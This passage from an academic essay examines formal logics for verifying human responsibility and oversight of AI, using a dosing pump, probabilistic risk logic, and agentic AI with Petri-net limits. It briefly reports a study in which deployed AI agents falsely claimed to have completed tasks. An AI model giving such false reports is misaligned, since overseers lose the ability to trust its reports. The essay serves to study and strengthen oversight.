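This seems to be a stronger objection to relying on explanations than to the tracing condition itself. A doctor working without a computer faces the same choices, and "both options were defensible, and I chose this one" is often an acceptable answer. Kozlovski himself allows that, for accountability, it may be enough to establish that a decision did not rest on bad reasons. The clinician is in a worse position if he takes the recommendation for the only correct answer. A modeller can test for this by adding propositions okA and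 okB, true when the respective mode is acceptable, and checking

K_c (okA ∧ okB)

wherever both are acceptable. This formula is a new suggestion, and it covers only whether the clinician knows that he has a choice. Another option is for the assistant to make no recommendation in such cases, but Kozlovski warns that it would then be much less useful if they are common.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* proposes a different standard, strict moral answerability, for people who delegate work to AI agents. Whoever sets an agent's rules owes others a justification for them, even if she is not at fault, because she had the opportunity to take precautions. On this account, aware_h should mean that h accepts this duty. A reviewer could then ask h for her reasons, which is a better test than a signature on a form.

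### Outcomes that nobody can guarantee

The pump always gives the same result for the same type and mode, but a trained controller may only make an overdose more or less likely. Suppose that on a device of type x, 1% of treatments in mode A and 20% in mode B lead to an overdose, and that these rates are reversed for type y. No mode then guarantees safety, so the formula 𝕂_c ⟨⟨c⟩⟩ X safe is false even at lx. Under a test based on this ability, nobody counts as responsible, even if the clinician knowingly picks the more dangerous mode.

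Gladyshev and colleagues designed their logic for such cases. Besides K_i and Y ("at the previous step"), it has two main operators:

- Pr(φ) ≥ α: given the actions just taken, the probability of reaching a state where φ is true was at least α.
- [δ_G] φ: if group G takes the actions δ_G, φ is true in every state that can follow, whatever everyone else does.

The printed definition of Y tests φ at the present state, but the paper's examples require the previous one.

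Pr refers to the last step, so it has the same value whether or not the harm occurred. The logic can therefore express responsibility for a risk even if no harm resulted. Criminal law has similar offences, such as leaving a firearm where a child can reach it.

For a single person, the formula for failing to keep a risk as low as possible simplifies to

∃r (Pr(harm) ≥ r ∧ Y ∃δ_c K_c [δ_c] Pr(harm) < r).

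In words, the risk was at least r, and the clinician had an action he knew would bring it below r. If he picks mode B at lx, this is true with r = 20%, whether or not this patient gets an overdose. If he picks either mode at ux, it is false, because as far as he knows, either mode could carry a 20% risk.

The logic can also express two other definitions of responsibility. Under one, people are responsible if the risk exceeds a fixed threshold and they knew how to prevent this. Under the other, they are responsible if they raised the risk above its previous level and knew how to avoid doing so.

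Gladyshev and colleagues compare the definitions using two examples. In the first, a patient has a 60% risk of dying without treatment, and treatments A, B and C reduce it to 55%, 30% and 10%. In the second, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can maintain its speed and keep that risk, speed up and raise it to 0.005%, or stop and reduce it to zero. The table lists the choices that lead to responsibility, using thresholds of 40% for the treatments and 0.001% for the car.

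| Definition | Treatments | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the threshold | A | speeding up |
| Not minimising the risk | A and B | maintaining speed and speeding up |
| Increasing the risk | none | speeding up |

The second definition is too strict for the car, which would have to leave the road to avoid responsibility. The third gives odd results for the pump. Before the clinician picks a mode, the probability that an overdose has occurred is zero, and both modes raise it. If he must pick one, he could not have avoided raising it and is not responsible. If he may also refuse to treat the patient, he is responsible whichever mode he picks, even the safer one. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions, and consider the logic itself their main contribution.

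A program can check a formula in time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the formula, but a short definition can stand for a very long formula. "There is an r" and "there is an action" abbreviate long lists of alternatives, which is possible because the logic allows only finitely many probability values. Definitions for groups must also rule out that a smaller group could have done the same, and a group of ten people contains 1,022 smaller groups.

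The logic also has no operator for "at some earlier point". Each Y goes back one step, so the modeller has to decide in advance how far back to look. This is fine for the dosing tree but would be a problem for a pump in continuous use.

The modeller supplies the probabilities. The formula K_c [δ_c] Pr(harm) < r also treats the clinician as knowing the risk of each mode for each type. A reviewer should therefore ask how the developer measured these risks and whether anyone told the clinician about them.

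### AI agents that act over many steps

An AI agent that plans and carries out long tasks is much harder to model than a pump with two modes. In the main example of *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, an agent handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. Each time it declines a meeting, there is a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, most of the requests it declines are from students, because they tend to ask at short notice. She considers supervising students an important duty and would reject this pattern, but she could not see it in any single refusal.

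If the model records only the current request, a check that every refusal has a good reason will pass. To find a pattern across refusals, the modeller has to include a count of declined students in the state and check a formula such as G (declined_students ≤ 3).

In *AI Social Responsibility as Reachability*, Basir (2026) generalises from cases like this, arguing that people can use temporal logic to detect violations but also need a separate model of how the system runs, because the logic describes behaviour without generating it. If that model leaves out how effects accumulate or how processes interact, a program can still check the formula, but the check won't show what caused the harm.

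Basir recommends Petri nets for this purpose. A Petri net consists of places that hold tokens and events that add, remove or move them. The designer forbids certain distributions of tokens and arranges the events so that no sequence of them can produce a forbidden distribution. In the research leader's case, each refusal by her agent could add a token to a place that holds at most three. The agent could not refuse a fourth student until she had reviewed the earlier cases and cleared the tokens.

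Basir is right that temporal logic needs a model, but model checking already uses one. The case for Petri nets in particular is weaker, since Basir concedes that other models can store history in their states, as the count of declined students does. A Petri net with a limit on the number of tokens has finitely many states, so an ordinary model checker can explore them. Petri nets make counts and parallel processes easier to see, but a modeller can omit a behaviour from a net as easily as from any other model.

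Omitting one possibility from a model can reverse the verdict on what somebody knows. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* cites a study in which researchers tried to make deployed agents fail. Some agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the system showed that they had not. If a model allows the message "done" only after the task is complete, the research leader knows that the task is complete as soon as she reads the message. If the model also allows false reports, she could see the same message whether or not the task is complete, so she doesn't know.

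A modeller can represent the agent's permissions instead of predicting its behaviour. In this model, the agent is part of the environment and may take any permitted action at any time, including sending a false report. If every path to harm in the model first passes through a traced state, the same is true of any real agent that stays within its permissions, provided that people see the same information as in the model. The check may fail because of actions the agent would never take, but a pass does not depend on predicting what it will do. Somebody still has to test that the agent cannot get around its permissions.

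Wood defends this kind of control for autonomous weapons, arguing that people can control a system through limits they set before deployment, even if they cannot intervene afterwards. He compares this to setting a thermostat, which then adjusts the heating without further instructions. If he forgets that a visiting colleague needs a warmer room, the thermostat is still under his control, and the failure is his.

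But limits on single actions would not have protected the students. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* therefore recommends that the person in charge regularly use human-readable records to inspect what the agent has done and revise its rules. Every revision changes the system, so somebody has to update the model and run the check again. The paper concludes that people should postpone deploying a high-risk agent if current technology cannot support this kind of oversight.

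### Questions to ask of a claimed verification

1. What exactly does the formula require, and must one person meet both clauses before the harm occurs?
2. If the result depends on somebody's power to stop the system, would that person understand enough to know when to use it?
3. Which tests with real users support the model's assumptions about what people know?
4. Does the system still pass if a user misreads the display or fails to draw an obvious conclusion?
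5. What is the evidence that the responsible person accepts being answerable, and could that person justify the decision?
6. Where do the probabilities come from, and do the people in the model actually know them?
7. What can the AI system do that the model leaves out, and what prevents it from doing so?
8. Did the program return a definite verdict, and has anyone changed the system since?
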